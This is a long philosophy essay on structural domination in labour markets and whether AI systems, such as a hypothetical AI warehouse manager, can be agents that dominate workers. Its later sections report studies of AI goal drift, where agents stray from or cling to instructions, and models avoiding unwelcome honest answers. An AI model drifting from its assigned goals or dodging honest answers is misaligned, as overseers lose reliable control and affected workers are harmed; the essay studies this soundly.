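In the late nineteenth century, a group of American labour reformers argued that wage workers could not be free while a few people owned the land, tools and materials. The political theorist Alex Gourevitch calls them "labor republicans". One of them, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, wrote that a worker could not produce anything "without giving himself a boss, or master".

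Suppose Ruth has left the warehouse and is looking for another job. No employer can give her orders yet, and she can turn down any one of them, but not all of them, because she owns no land or machinery with which to earn a living. *Structural Domination and Freedom in the Labor Market* (Bryan 2022) quotes Gourevitch's reasons why workers need an employer, which are that they cannot steal or rely on charity, and "even if some can become owners not all can". Whichever employer Ruth accepts will have uncontrolled power over her. She is therefore not free to live without a master, and since no particular employer is her master yet, her lack of freedom must come from something other than an employer's power over her.

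Gourevitch concludes that the worker has many masters, rather than that the labour market itself dominates her. A Roman slave-owner relied on other citizens to defend the laws of slavery and catch runaways, and Gourevitch holds that these citizens dominated the slaves too. Similarly, he thinks everyone who owns productive property and is willing to defend the system of private ownership dominates every worker. So Gourevitch doesn't believe in domination without dominators. He thinks Pettit recognises too few dominators because Pettit expects a dominator to have particular victims in mind.

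*Up Close and Personal*, a conference paper on domination at work, objects that Gourevitch has no good reason to count only owners as dominators, since a think-tank employee who writes in praise of free markets also supports the property system, and so does a worker who is ready to uphold it. The paper treats all these people as causes of domination rather than as dominators. On this view, having to take a job is bad because nearly every job puts the worker under a boss. Anyone who objects to the boss's power therefore already has a reason to change the property system that pushes workers into these jobs.

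This seems right about the property owners, most of whom could do nothing to Ruth in particular. Pettit then has to say that before Ruth signs a contract, she is at great risk of domination but not yet dominated. That is a little awkward, because she may already have reason to be careful. For instance, she might stay out of a campaign for better ventilation in case her next employer hears about it.

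Gourevitch's argument also depends on what counts as a reasonable alternative to taking a job. Bryan borrows a test from the philosopher G. A. Cohen, on which an option is unacceptable if it is worse than the one the person takes and also "particularly bad". Going hungry is clearly unacceptable on this test, but living off a relative for a while is harder to judge. The political theorist Robert Taylor thinks governments could give workers good alternatives by making employers compete harder and giving every citizen some capital. Workers could then change jobs easily or start their own firms. Pettit has made a similar case for a basic income. Gourevitch answers that workers would still have to work for someone. This is plausible if they only have more employers to choose from, but not if the basic income is enough to live on.

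Bryan argues that even good alternatives to a job would not be enough to free someone from structural domination. A grower might own her fields and have no boss, but still depend every spring on a loan from the only local bank. Bryan therefore defines structural domination in the economy as dependence on other people's cooperation or permission to do productive work. Cordelli objects that, by this definition, almost everyone is dominated. Even a New Yorker who lives on her rents relies on many people, and on financial markets whose participants she cannot force to consider her interests.

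### When competition dictates to owners

The political theorist William Clare Roberts thinks a conclusion like this is correct, and finds it in Karl Marx. Suppose a bakery owner wants to use better flour and give his bakers longer breaks. If rival bakeries don't do the same, their bread will be cheaper and he will lose his customers. To stay in business, he has to produce whatever is most profitable, regardless of what he thinks is worth producing.

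On this reading of Marx, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises, the market resembles a slave-master in two ways. First, the baker's own judgment counts for little because he depends on what sells, just as a slave's does because he depends on his master's will. Second, neither the baker nor the slave can contest the power over him. If the baker brings out a better or cheaper loaf, he only adds to the competition that everyone faces. Roberts describes each producer as "a slave to the decisions of others". These are ordinary decisions about what to buy, make and sell, and the people who make them usually can't foresee their effect on the baker, let alone intend it. Roberts therefore thinks that market forces can dominate without a dominator, even though they consist only of people's actions.

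Pettit and Lovett start from the same fact and reach the opposite conclusion. According to Bryan, they treat exchange in a competitive market as a model of non-domination, because prices there depend on everybody's preferences and nobody can impose them. They are right that the baker has no master if domination means being subject to someone's will, but Roberts is right that prices dominate him if it means being subject to any power that one cannot check or direct. The baker can reasonably complain that he can't run his business as he thinks best, but he could not change the price of bread by winning any particular person's favour.

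### Do hard-pressed bosses dominate?

If competition leaves the baker no choice, perhaps he doesn't dominate his workers either. *Up Close and Personal* sets out this argument from market constraint, though it rejects the conclusion:

1. An agent dominates someone only if it can choose whether to interfere with them.
2. Competition leaves bosses no real choice about how to treat their workers.
3. So bosses do not dominate their workers.

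To support the idea that a dominator needs a choice, the paper gives the example of a kidnapper who forces someone at gunpoint to guard a prisoner. The prisoner is subject to the kidnapper's will, not the guard's.

Vrousalis, in *The Capitalist Cage*, answers that prison guards and slave-owners still dominate even when a structure constrains what they do. In his view, such constraints help explain how dominators gain power over others, and do not take that power away. He also points out that perfect competition can leave some people with great wealth and others with nothing to sell but their labour.

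Whether a constrained boss dominates depends on what he can still decide. A fall in the price of cotton might have forced a planter to sell five slaves, but he could still choose which five. Competition might force Ruth's old company to dismiss ten packers but leave it free to include anyone who had talked to a newspaper. Most bosses have this discretion over individuals even when they can do little about the wage bill, so they still have a real choice.

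It would be true only if competition also determined who had to be dismissed, for instance because the company would fail unless it dismissed its ten slowest packers. Someone in Ruth's position would then have nothing to fear from the company's dislike of her. She would still have no control over whether she kept her job, and Roberts would say the market dominated her.

### Dominator, dominated and regulator

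Vrousalis gives structures a specific role in domination without making them dominators. Suppose a man finds a woman in a pit and demands an extortionate price for pulling her out. He would have treated a man the same way, and a man could just as easily have been in the pit. Vrousalis calls this interpersonal domination. Now suppose someone pushes only women into pits, which enables men to charge for rescuing them. The domination is now structural and involves three parties: the men who dominate, the women they dominate, and the "regulator" who pushes the women in.

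A regulator can be an agent, a social role or a norm. According to Vrousalis, capitalists dominate workers under capitalism, and the chief regulator is the state, which enforces property rights and contracts. A regulator must do more than help to cause domination. For example, if a man trips over a wire and causes the death of a feminist leader, patriarchy may survive because of him, but he is not a regulator, because his clumsiness does not express or uphold any sexist rule.

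Vrousalis compares the regulator to a cathedral's roof, which gives the walls the power to support one another but lacks that power itself. He says people who believe structures can dominate "confuse grounds with subjects", meaning that they mistake what makes domination possible for what dominates. This is a fair point about a norm, which cannot demand anything from anyone, but it is less convincing about the regulator in his own example. A regulator who can push women into pits whenever he likes surely has more power over them than the men who pull them out. If the state is a group agent and workers do not control it, it may be their dominator as well as a regulator.

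The theory also explains how dominators can hold power as a class without planning to. Vrousalis imagines a prison with 990 prisoners and 10 guards, where prisoners can become guards by squeezing through a few loopholes in the cells. Each guard benefits from keeping order and not letting too many prisoners through. The guards therefore remain at about 1% of the population, though nobody intends this and the guards make no agreement with each other. In another version, guards and prisoners elect a warden to improve life for everyone, and the proportion stays the same. Vrousalis thinks liberal capitalism resembles this second prison, because workers can vote but remain under the power of capitalists.

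The philosopher Lillian Cicerchia agrees with Pettit's critics that his definition of domination is too narrow, but she too thinks that a theory needs agents to explain how structural domination persists. On her account, the way firms organise work gives people incentives to build structures on purpose, and these structures dominate in ways that nobody intended. For example, a company might start hiring through agencies to save money. If its rivals copied it, packers everywhere could lose their secure jobs, though no company intended this. People's intentions depend in turn on their social positions, since a packer has no reason to look for ways to cut the cost of packers. Cicerchia's position is closest to the claim that structures give agents dominating power, but she adds that agents keep making the structures.

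### The mugger's position

In *Does a Mugger Dominate?*, Gädeke argues that a mugger dominates his victim only if social norms support his power. She imagines a mugger in a park in a sexist society, where men who rob women usually get away with it and men who rob men do not. He dominates every woman he has noticed in the park, including those he isn't pointing his gun at. He does not dominate the men, although he could shoot them just as easily.

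The mugger's power depends on people who may never enter the park, such as neighbours who think that a woman walking alone is asking for trouble. These people, whom Gädeke calls "peripheral agents", uphold the norms that let him dominate women, though they do not themselves dominate the women.

These norms also affect women whom no particular man has power over. Gädeke describes a woman who works at a helpdesk for women, lives in a women's community and avoids relationships with men. Advertisers still use women's bodies to sell cars, and men still comment on her looks in the street. Pettit would say she is at risk of domination. Gädeke says she already suffers "systemic domination", because the norms deny her an equal say in what it means to be a woman. Gädeke denies that "the system as such" has any power of its own. She thinks domination can exist without a dominator but still requires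 agents, because the disempowerment comes from the everyday conduct of countless people, none of whom dominates this woman individually.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a case that favours her view of the mugger. A man who has just escaped from slavery robs an elderly slave-owner. The slave-owner is at the robber's mercy for a few minutes, but it would be strange to call the robber the master when any white passer-by could have him captured and returned to slavery.

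A long kidnapping is a harder case for Gädeke. Suppose a man keeps a prisoner in a hidden cellar for ten years, in a society where everyone would rush to free her if they knew. Gädeke suggests that such a case may be at the limit of her theory, and says we should ask why the neighbours and police did nothing. They may have done nothing simply because he hid the cellar well. Gädeke could add that the prisoner is still a free person in the eyes of the law, even though she has lost nearly all her free choices. That is true, but for ten years the prisoner has needed one man's permission to eat, and that seems enough to make him her master.

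Other republicans make domination depend even more on institutions. Henry Richardson and James Bohman hold that a dominator must be able to impose duties through an institution that people recognise. A gunman can force his victim to hand over a wallet, but he cannot give him a duty to do so, whereas slave law gave slaves a duty to obey. Blunt (2015), in *On the Source, Site, and Modes of Domination*, replies that people whom traffickers hold in illegal debt bondage would then not count as dominated. Gädeke's version avoids this objection when informal norms protect the traffickers, but not when the traffickers succeed by secrecy alone.

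### Source and site

Blunt distinguishes the source of domination from its site. The source is where the power comes from, which may be personal, such as a gun or great strength, or social, such as a law or custom. The site is where the power operates. It is interactional if one agent can interfere at will with another, and systemic if the rules themselves restrict people who cannot challenge them.

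On Pettit and Lovett's facilitation view, a structure can be a source of domination, but the site is always a relationship between agents. Blunt rejects it because he thinks that either source can go with either site:

| Source of the power | Interactional site | Systemic site |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | A lone gunman robs a passer-by | A gunman robs a passer-by under a rule that his accomplice enforces |
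| Social | A master owns a slave | Courts apply apartheid laws exactly as written |

In the case of the accomplice, a gunman demands a passer-by's wallet and promises not to shoot if he gets it. His accomplice will club the gunman if he breaks the promise. The victim knows exactly how he will be treated, but he had no say in the rule. Blunt thinks the same is true of black citizens under an ideally orderly apartheid, where the courts are independent and no official can treat anyone worse than the law requires.

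Lovett disagrees about apartheid. He holds that power is not arbitrary if publicly known and impartially enforced rules constrain it, even if the people subject to it don't control those rules. On his view, this orderly apartheid would be unfair but not dominating. Blunt answers that people who can't dispute the rules that make them inferior will fail the eyeball test however carefully the courts apply those rules. Blunt has the stronger argument under Pettit's definition, which requires control by the people affected.

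But Blunt's argument doesn't show that structures dominate by themselves. The white minority makes the apartheid laws, and it can change them through a legislature that is a group agent. He says that the dominators in a systemic case are whoever shapes the rules. A university officer who must turn away students of the wrong religion is only an "agent of domination", because she has no discretion. Pettit could accept all this and say that the legislators dominate the students through her.

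The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports another objection to the facilitation view, from Hasan. If law is only one source of power among others, a slave-owner does not differ essentially from a back-alley bandit, since both have an uncontrolled power to interfere. Hasan thinks this misdescribes slavery. Defenders of the facilitation view can reply that the owner's power covers the slave's whole life, while the bandit's lasts a few minutes, and that the law closes off the slave's escape. These differences are large, but they are differences of degree, and Hasan wants a difference in kind. He even denies that individuals as such ever dominate. On his view the kidnapper in the cellar is not a dominator, so he faces the same difficulty as Gädeke.

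### A person whom anyone may enslave

Hasan also discusses people who have no master but could become slaves at any time. Suppose a country's law lets any citizen claim a person without identity papers as a slave. Samuel has no papers, but nobody owns him yet.

If Samuel lives in a town, the facilitation view can explain what is wrong. His neighbours know that he has no papers, and any of them could claim him tomorrow with the help of the police. An owner would have more power over him than they do, but each neighbour already has uncontrolled power to interfere with him and therefore dominates him.

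Suppose that Samuel hides in a forest where nobody knows about him. Pettit holds that a dominator must know its own power, and Gädeke notes that this rule applies even when the victim has escaped notice only by taking precautions. On this view, no citizen dominates Samuel, even though he dares not light a fire or go to market. This should trouble republicans, who reject Friedman's theory because it gives the same result for a wife who keeps out of her violent husband's way.

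Their best reply is that the state dominates Samuel. He has no influence over the legislature, which can keep or repeal the slave law as it pleases. The legislature knows there are people without papers, though it doesn't know about him individually. As *Up Close and Personal* points out, Pettit already allows that the distant owners of a corporation can dominate workers whom they know only as numbers on a page.

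This reply requires an agent that could change the law. Lovett imagines an island whose slave-owners realise that slavery is wrong and leave for ever, without repealing the slave law. He concludes that the slaves are no longer dominated, because nobody is left who can interfere with them. His conclusion is hard to dispute, but the example doesn't show that a working structure cannot dominate, because a law that nobody will enforce no longer determines what anyone can do.

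Blunt suggests a harder case, in which a legislator lays down apartheid laws and then dies. Machines with no will of their own enforce the laws impartially, and nobody can reprogram them. The privileged group can't change the laws either, so it doesn't dominate anyone. Blunt tentatively calls this a possible case of "pure" systemic domination. Someone who holds the facilitation view has to treat the machines like a wall built long ago. The wall may ruin the lives of the people behind it, but nobody decides whether they may leave. Someone who thinks domination is mainly about inferior standing will find this unsatisfactory, because the laws still mark one group as inferior.

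### Power without a will

Those who think that structures dominate by themselves must answer the objection that a dominator needs a will, which a structure lacks. Cordelli argues that if domination is subjection to a will, structures cannot dominate, but if it is subjection to any uncontrolled power, hurricanes dominate too. The obvious reply is to count only powers that people create and that rank some people above others. Sexist norms meet this condition, so the reply is compatible with Gädeke's account of systemic domination. But Cordelli argues that prices do not meet it, because everyone is equally subject to them, so this reply does not work for Roberts's claim that the market dominates people.

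Prices affect people differently. A rise in rents may force a tenant out of her home and make her landlord rich. But if the tenant now has to keep on good terms with the landlord because she could not afford to move, the landlord has gained power over her. As the facilitation view would lead us to expect, the landlord can gain this power without the market being a master.

The same condition helps answer the worry that all social life is domination. For example, everyone speaks a language whose rules they did not choose and cannot change alone. Gädeke replies that language normally empowers all its speakers and lets each of them help shape it, whereas sexist norms empower some people by disempowering others. Her test also gives a sensible result when speech does rank people, such as when employers treat a regional accent as a sign of stupidity. Roberts can't use this test, because he holds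 that the market dominates rich and poor alike. He may be describing a real loss of control, but a government couldn't use his theory to decide whom to protect first.

Lovett recommends calling the orderly apartheid "unfair" instead, so that "domination" does not have to cover every social evil. Cordelli doubts that "injustice" fits Roberts's market any better than "domination" does. She argues that if markets make people unable to answer for the results of their choices, then nobody is responsible for those results, and they are bad in the way that a hurricane is bad. On her view, failing to put things right afterwards can still be unjust.

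Cordelli raises two objections to the view that the state is responsible because it upholds the market. A single state may be unable to control capitalism, and if the state is the dominator, all its citizens share in the domination, including the poorest. The first objection identifies a real limit of the facilitation view. A legislature can repeal a slave law, but no government can change a world market, and no legislature can simply repeal sexism. The second objection is weaker, because citizens whose votes count for little may have little part in what their state does.

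### Cordelli's account of what is wrong with capitalism

Cordelli thinks republicans are wrong to concentrate on the owner's power over workers, because owning a factory is not enough to give anyone that power. Investors must also expect future profits from the factory. In the early 1980s, the US Federal Reserve raised interest rates to fight inflation, and investors held on to their money rather than put it into manufacturing. Factories closed and two million jobs disappeared, although the machines worked as well as before and the workers were still willing to work. In 2019, by contrast, investors valued the ride-sharing company Lyft at $15 billion, although it was unprofitable and didn't own its cars.

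Cordelli concludes that a capitalist differs from a slave-master, who has power over his slave simply because the law makes him the owner. This is a good objection to the claim that everyone who owns productive property necessarily dominates workers, but it does not show that employers lack power while their businesses are running. For that conclusion, Cordelli argues separately that a job offer only adds to a worker's options, and that an employee who may legally leave suffers no interference if her employer did not cause her lack of other options. The point about offers is fair when Ruth is unemployed. Once she has a job, however, a threat to dismiss her for speaking out replaces an option she already has with a worse one, whoever is to blame for the lack of other jobs.

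Cordelli objects that capitalism lets private investors decide what the future will be like. Investment determines which industries grow, where the jobs are and whether green energy replaces oil, and investors choose by trying to guess what other investors will think profitable. Cordelli calls this alienation rather than domination, because nobody rules through the process. She means that citizens cannot see their society as something they have made together, or as a reflection of what they value.

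To explain why this matters even if the results are good, Cordelli imagines a computer that decides whether you will have children and what career you will follow. It is reliable and open about its reasons, and you could reasonably endorse every decision. She thinks something would still be wrong, because you would have no part in shaping your life and could not regard it as your own. She argues that investment markets do the same to a whole society, and that they lack the computer's good judgment.

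On this view, citizens would have to plan investment together. Giving workers control of their factories would not be enough, since investment would still determine which factories survived. Cordelli leaves open how well such planning could work, though she mentions proposals for workers, customers, suppliers and local communities to own firms jointly and coordinate their decisions, while markets continue to supply information.

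She adds that people under capitalism typically feel powerless and detached, whereas people under a master feel the need to ingratiate themselves. Her description of capitalism fits the baker, who can't change the price of bread by pleasing anyone, but not the finance minister who keeps reassuring investors or the worker who laughs at her manager's jokes.

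## Whether an AI system is an agent in the sense domination requires

Cordelli compares investment markets to a computer that decides whether you will have children and what career you will follow. Unlike a market, the computer might have a will. If it did, and nobody could check its power, it would be your master, as well as leaving you with a life you could not regard as your own. On the view that only agents dominate, the computer could dominate you only if it represented its surroundings, pursued goals and knew what it could do to you.

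### The company as a kind of artificial intelligence

List argues that anyone who already believes in group agents should find artificial ones unsurprising. Companies and AI systems are both non-human, and both can pursue goals and make decisions that change people's lives. He suggests that group agents are a special case of artificial intelligence. He borrows Rohit Parikh's phrase "social software" for procedures, such as voting systems, that work like computations but are carried out by people. The bakery chain's board, for example, takes in reports, combines them by fixed rules and produces a decision. On this view, agency can run on at least three kinds of hardware, which are biological in humans and animals, electronic in AI systems, and social in companies.

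This is a good reason not to rule out machines just because people made them, but it doesn't show that any particular machine is an agent. List himself thinks that some weaker systems may be best viewed as advanced tools.

List uses Dennett's intentional stance to tell whether something is an agent. Dennett defines an intentional system as anything we can predict "usefully and voluminously" by treating it as rational. List disagrees slightly. He thinks an agent is something that really has beliefs, goals and the capacity to act on them, and that successful prediction is only good evidence of this.

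The disagreement matters for AI systems that learn from human writing, because they can sound like almost any kind of agent. List compares Dennett's test to Alan Turing's imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in written conversation. He expects systems that do well on one to do well on the other. But a machine could talk exactly like a stern manager and then act in ways unrelated to what it said. A better test is whether the beliefs and goals we infer from some of a system's behaviour predict the rest of its behaviour.

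### An AI system in the manager's job

Suppose Ruth's old warehouse replaces its site manager with an AI agent. The agent's core is a language model, a program that developers train on large amounts of text and then train further to follow instructions. A language model by itself only responds to text with text. Developers turn it into an agent by connecting it to software that lets it read records, keep notes, send messages and take other actions, and by running it repeatedly as the results come in. The company tells the agent to keep deliveries on time and lets it assign shifts and dismiss packers.

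We would naturally say that the agent thinks Ruth is slow, or wants the morning orders out by noon. Recent experiments give some evidence about how seriously to take such descriptions.

### Does it have beliefs?

In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested whether a single number, interpreted as a degree of belief, could predict a model's answers to very different questions about the same case. They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three areas. The models had to judge whether a patient had kidney disease, whether a player in a game of hidden roles was secretly the werewolf, and which of two groups in a social science experiment would score higher. Smolin and Wilder used 16 prompts per case to elicit probabilities, decisions and bets.

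Smolin and Wilder then estimated the model's belief from some of its answers and used that estimate to predict the others. For the most capable models, the predictions put cases in the right order about 80 to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Simply asking one of the best models for a probability gave over 90% of this predictive power. Weaker models were much harder to predict, and they often changed their decisions when the researchers presented the same choice as a bet.

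This is close to what Dennett's test requires, and the trend as models become more capable supports it. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), a test of honesty in AI systems, likewise found that larger models gave more consistent answers about what they took to be true. But Smolin and Wilder studied only one-off decisions, whereas a manager makes thousands of connected ones. They also accept that a sceptic could agree with all their results and still deny that the models have beliefs.

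Another of their experiments raises a doubt about who would hold the beliefs. They had two models reason about the same case several times from scratch, and asked repeatedly for a probability after each piece of reasoning. About half the variation in the answers depended on which piece of reasoning came before. Two runs of the AI manager could therefore read the same records and reach different views of Ruth. If each run starts afresh, Ruth has something like a new manager each time. But if the runs share notes and build on one another's conclusions, the system as a whole can keep a view of her, much as a company does when its staff change.

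A belief can also be confident but fragile. Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, give the example of a model that is equally sure that Paris is in France and that Oslo is in Norway, but has not ruled out that Oslo is in Sweden. They trained classifiers to tell from a model's internal activity whether it treated a statement as true, false or neither. They then checked how often each belief survived when they combined it with another statement that the model did not reject. Across 12 models, beliefs about the locations of cities typically survived 88% of these combinations, compared with 71% for beliefs about the uses of medicines. In most of their comparisons, the less stable beliefs also shifted more when someone challenged them in conversation, even if the model had started out equally confident. An AI manager might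 therefore change its opinion of Ruth if she argued with it for long enough, but a human manager might do the same.

The harder problem is that different combinations of beliefs and goals can explain the same behaviour. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) illustrates this with a dog. We can work out what a dog believes about unattended food because we already know it wants the food. We are unsure of both a language model's beliefs and its goals, and when it contradicts itself, it may be unclear which statement to count as its real view.

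The problem is less serious for the AI manager, because it assigns shifts as well as talking, and its instructions give us a good first guess about what it is trying to achieve. Such systems also often keep their plans and memories in ordinary English. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) argues that they therefore have beliefs and desires even on Jerry Fodor's demanding theory, which requires an agent to think in sentences of an inner language. But a written plan is good evidence of a goal only if the system acts on it.

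### Does it have goals?

The company has given the AI manager a goal, but researchers have also looked for goals that nobody assigned. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) repeatedly offered 20 models a choice between two tasks and had them start on the one they chose. The models chose the shorter version of a task more often when the work was tedious, such as sorting words alphabetically, than when it was creative, such as inventing metaphors. They also avoided questions whose honest answer would be unwelcome. More capable models had stronger preferences and were less likely to prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

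Wang and colleagues think that training does not easily explain many of these preferences, since developers often reward models for doing tedious work. Such preferences could affect the people under an AI manager. A manager that disliked giving unwelcome answers might keep putting off a packer whose request it had to refuse, even though the company had never told it to delay.

Other results suggest that these preferences are shallow. Several models in the same experiments strongly favoured an option because of its position on the screen, and Wang and colleagues had to correct for this. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) reviews research reporting that models' choices also vary with how the task is presented and which character the model is playing. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) reports that a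 model's stated preferences describe its later actions substantially less well than preferences inferred from its choices.

Even consistent choices may not amount to goals. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), seven models chose between pairs of outcomes, and a single ranking for each model and subject predicted about 94% of the model's further choices. Yet the paper's subtitle refers to a "utility-behavior gap", and Wang and colleagues mention that Zhou and Ackerman tried to use models' preferences to make them work better, with no reliable effect. If a system ranks one outcome above another but works no harder to bring it about, the ranking is not functioning as a goal.

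However, the AI manager may not need its own goals if it reliably pursues the one it has been given. *Technical Report* (2025), an early study of "goal drift", found that all the agents it tested tended to stray from their instructions on long tasks when something in their surroundings pushed them towards another goal. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the test with newer models. Each model ran a simulated investment fund with instructions to maximise profit, while news and messages from stakeholders pushed it to favour low-emission companies. Over 30 rounds, every model except the older GPT-4o-mini followed its instructions almost perfectly.

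The newer models did worse when they took over a fund that GPT-4o-mini had steered away from its goal. Several of them continued its mistakes, and only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the original goal. In another test, Menon and colleagues reversed the instructions partway through. The GPT and Gemini models switched at once, but the standard versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3 kept pursuing the old goal. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may be steadier.

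These results make it doubtful that such systems have firm goals of their own, because what they pursue depends so much on their instructions and the record in front of them, but a dominator doesn't need firm goals. A kind master is still a master partly because he might change his mind, and an AI manager whose aims could drift would give Ruth the same reason to worry. Drift would count against the manager being an agent only if its behaviour became too erratic for any set of goals to explain, as can happen in a company whose departments routinely lie to each other.

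### How long can it pursue a task?

An agent must also be able to act on its beliefs and goals. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures this ability by a "time horizon", which is the time a skilled human would need for a task that the system completes half of the time. Menon and colleagues cite an earlier finding that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. By May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* listed a horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

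METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current set of tasks. A system with a 16-hour horizon would fail at half of the tasks of that length, so it could not necessarily run a warehouse for two working days. Completing a well-defined task is also easier than keeping to a goal for months while people argue about it.

Dominating someone, however, requires much less sustained competence than running a warehouse. Pettit's life-savers could dominate the beachgoers although they had plans for only a few situations. The AI manager could dismiss Ruth with one message, so it might have power over her job even if it was too unreliable to do the rest of a manager's work well.

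### Can a program use power at will?

A dominator must be able to choose whether to interfere. In *Can AI systems have free will?*, List (2025) responds to the objection that a program can only do what its code makes it do by giving three conditions for free will. The system must be an intentional agent, it must have different courses of action open to it, and its beliefs and goals must make the difference to which one it takes. An adult signing a contract normally meets these conditions, while a sleepwalker does not.

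List proposes that we ask whether we have as good reason to explain an AI system's behaviour by its choices as we have for human beings. He does not require the system to be unpredictable or to escape the laws of nature. Human beings consist of cells that obey those laws, and we still explain what people do by their choices. He leaves open whether any current system qualifies.

The warehouse could use a program that dismisses anyone who is late three times. The rule fully explains what the program does, so whoever wrote the rule made the only real choice. The AI manager is different if it considers Ruth's record, the season and her recent complaint before it decides. If the best explanation of her dismissal is that it thought she was slow and it wanted faster deliveries, the AI manager made a choice in List's sense.

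It must also know that it has the power. The company's software would normally give the AI manager a description of the actions it can take, including dismissal, and the system can act on that description. A company is similarly aware of its power through its records. But a program that scores job applications might have no information about what employers do with the scores. It could keep Ruth out of work across a city without representing any power over her. On Pettit's account, that program would not dominate her, although the people who relied on its scores might.

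### Who gave it its goals?

One objection is that the AI manager's goals belong to the people who built it or wrote its instructions. But founders also give companies their goals. List also compares designers to parents, who do much to shape their children but are not the agents of what those children do as adults. He adds that some AI systems might evolve inside a simulation and so have no designer in the ordinary sense.

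Companies can usually revise their goals through their own procedures, whereas developers and owners normally set an AI agent's goals. This gives other people a way to control the agent, if they use it, but the agent still has discretion in the meantime. An agent told to keep deliveries on time can still choose which packers to dismiss, just as a planter could still choose which slaves to sell when the price of cotton fell.

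*Is Corporate Responsibility Relevant to Artificial Intelligence Responsibility?*, by Bhargava and Velasquez (2019), shows how independent of its maker a system can become. They imagine a racist programmer who writes a program for approving mortgages and later gives up his racist beliefs. The program goes on rejecting the same people. They contrast this with a racist group whose members all reform and then begin to remove its racist policies.

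The contrast is a little too sharp, because a bank's written lending rules can also outlast the prejudices behind them until someone notices, and its staff can replace a program once they know what it is doing. But Bhargava and Velasquez are right that a program need not change when its makers change their minds, so if the mortgage system is an agent at all, its will is not simply that of its makers.

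Their example also fits a distinction List draws between companies and machines. A company's beliefs depend entirely on what its members think and do, so he and Pettit needed the impossibility theorem to show that a company's view is more than a tally of its members' views. No such theorem is available for AI systems, but List thinks none is needed, because human attitudes only help cause an AI system's attitudes and do not constitute them.

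### Consciousness and responsibility

AI systems may not be conscious, but List thinks companies are not conscious either, and that a lack of consciousness affects only whether they count morally for their own sake. An AI system without experiences could therefore dominate people even if nobody could wrong it by dominating it. Anyone who thinks real beliefs require consciousness can deny that the AI manager is an agent, but then has to explain why a company would be one.

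List applies the same conditions for responsibility to AI systems as to companies, and in 2021 he thought existing AI systems did not meet them. But failing to meet them would not prevent an AI system from dominating people, since the seven-year-old king dominates his subjects although he is too young to be responsible.

An AI system's lack of responsibility affects what people can do about its power. Bhargava and Velasquez compare punishing a self-driving car for killing someone to shooting arrows at the sky after a tornado. When a court fines a company, somebody loses money, usually the shareholders, but an AI manager with no property has nothing to lose. An external check on it would probably have to limit what it can do, let workers appeal to someone else, or put pressure on the people who run it.

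### The people inside a company

One objection is that a company is an agent we can reason with only because it contains people who understand reasons, and an AI system contains no such people. When Ruth complained about the ventilation, somebody at the warehouse could see why bad air mattered.

List accepts that a company's ability to respond to reasons may depend entirely on its members. But he thinks what matters is whether the company as a whole responds, and that a machine might do the same by other means. He did not claim in 2021 that any AI system had done so. Language models can now discuss reasons fluently, but what they say they prefer does not always match what they do, so their fluency should not be taken at face value. If Ruth explained to the AI manager why a dismissal was unfair, it might agree with her and dismiss her anyway. That would be a serious fault, but it would not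 by itself show that the manager is not an agent, since a human robber can also listen politely to his victim and still rob him.

The power may even be more complete without people. A human manager might refuse to carry out a cruel order, or quietly warn Ruth in advance. She would lose that protection, although it is not an adequate external check because it depends on the manager's good will.

Bhargava and Velasquez argue that a company has no control over what its members make it do, because it can act only through them. They compare it to a person who has to commit a crime because an evil neuroscientist has altered their brain. An AI system does not act through other agents, so it does not have this excuse. They conclude that it may be easier to argue directly that AI systems are responsible than to start by arguing that companies are.

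Bhargava and Velasquez's comparison with the neuroscientist treats a company's members as outsiders who take control of it. On List and Pettit's theory, the company's agency consists of its members' organised activity, so that activity does not override the company's will, just as a person's brain activity does not force her to act against her own. A hostile takeover, or a few managers who ignore the company's procedures, would fit the comparison better. But Bhargava and Velasquez's advice to argue directly is sound for domination as well. The example of companies can show that an agent need not be human, but showing that an AI system is an agent requires evidence about its own behaviour.

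### If companies can dominate, can AI systems?

Someone who accepts that companies can dominate has no principled reason to exempt AI systems. She has agreed that a dominator can be an artefact, lack consciousness and have purposes set by other people. She still has to assess each system separately. There is strong evidence that the most capable models have beliefs, at least in one-off decisions. The evidence that they have goals of their own is mixed, but an assigned goal and some discretion may be enough for agency. She could reasonably regard the best current systems as limited agents, rather like the life-savers, and the program that counts late arrivals as a tool. Even then, the AI manager would dominate Ruth only if neither Ruth nor anyone protecting her controlled its power.

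If someone denies that companies can dominate, whether she should say the same of AI systems depends on her reason. She may think that a company is just the people in it. That objection does not apply to a machine, so she could consistently believe that no company ever dominated Ruth but that an AI system now does. If she agrees with Kolodny that people can be inferior only to other natural individuals, she will treat Ruth's complaint about her rank as a complaint against the human beings behind the machine. And if she thinks that every dominator must be conscious or morally responsible, she will probably exclude both companies and today's AI systems, though she may later have to change her mind about AI systems.

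Hasan and Roberts think that domination does not require an agent. On their views, even if the AI manager had no beliefs or goals, the system of rules and markets that gave it control over Ruth's job could still dominate her.

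## Whether power exercised through AI belongs to the system, its owner or no one

When the AI manager dismisses Ruth, it may be unclear whose power she was under. Her employer bought the system, another company built it, and people in both companies influenced what it treats as good work. If they hold all the power, the AI manager is only their instrument, like the tiger a landlord lets loose on his tenants.

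According to Hamilton, Jacob Sparks and Athmeya Jayaram think algorithms cannot dominate because they have no wills. They add that automated government could make people freer, since it leaves officials less room to act on their moods and prejudices. But this works only if citizens can challenge the decisions and the machine does not "simply transmit the will of its creators".

Their claim about wills is too general if some AI systems are limited agents, but it is true of the program that dismisses anyone who is late three times. Ruth can plan around that rule more easily than around a manager's temper. But the company can still change the rule whenever it likes, so she remains subject to the company's power.

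### Maas on the people behind the system

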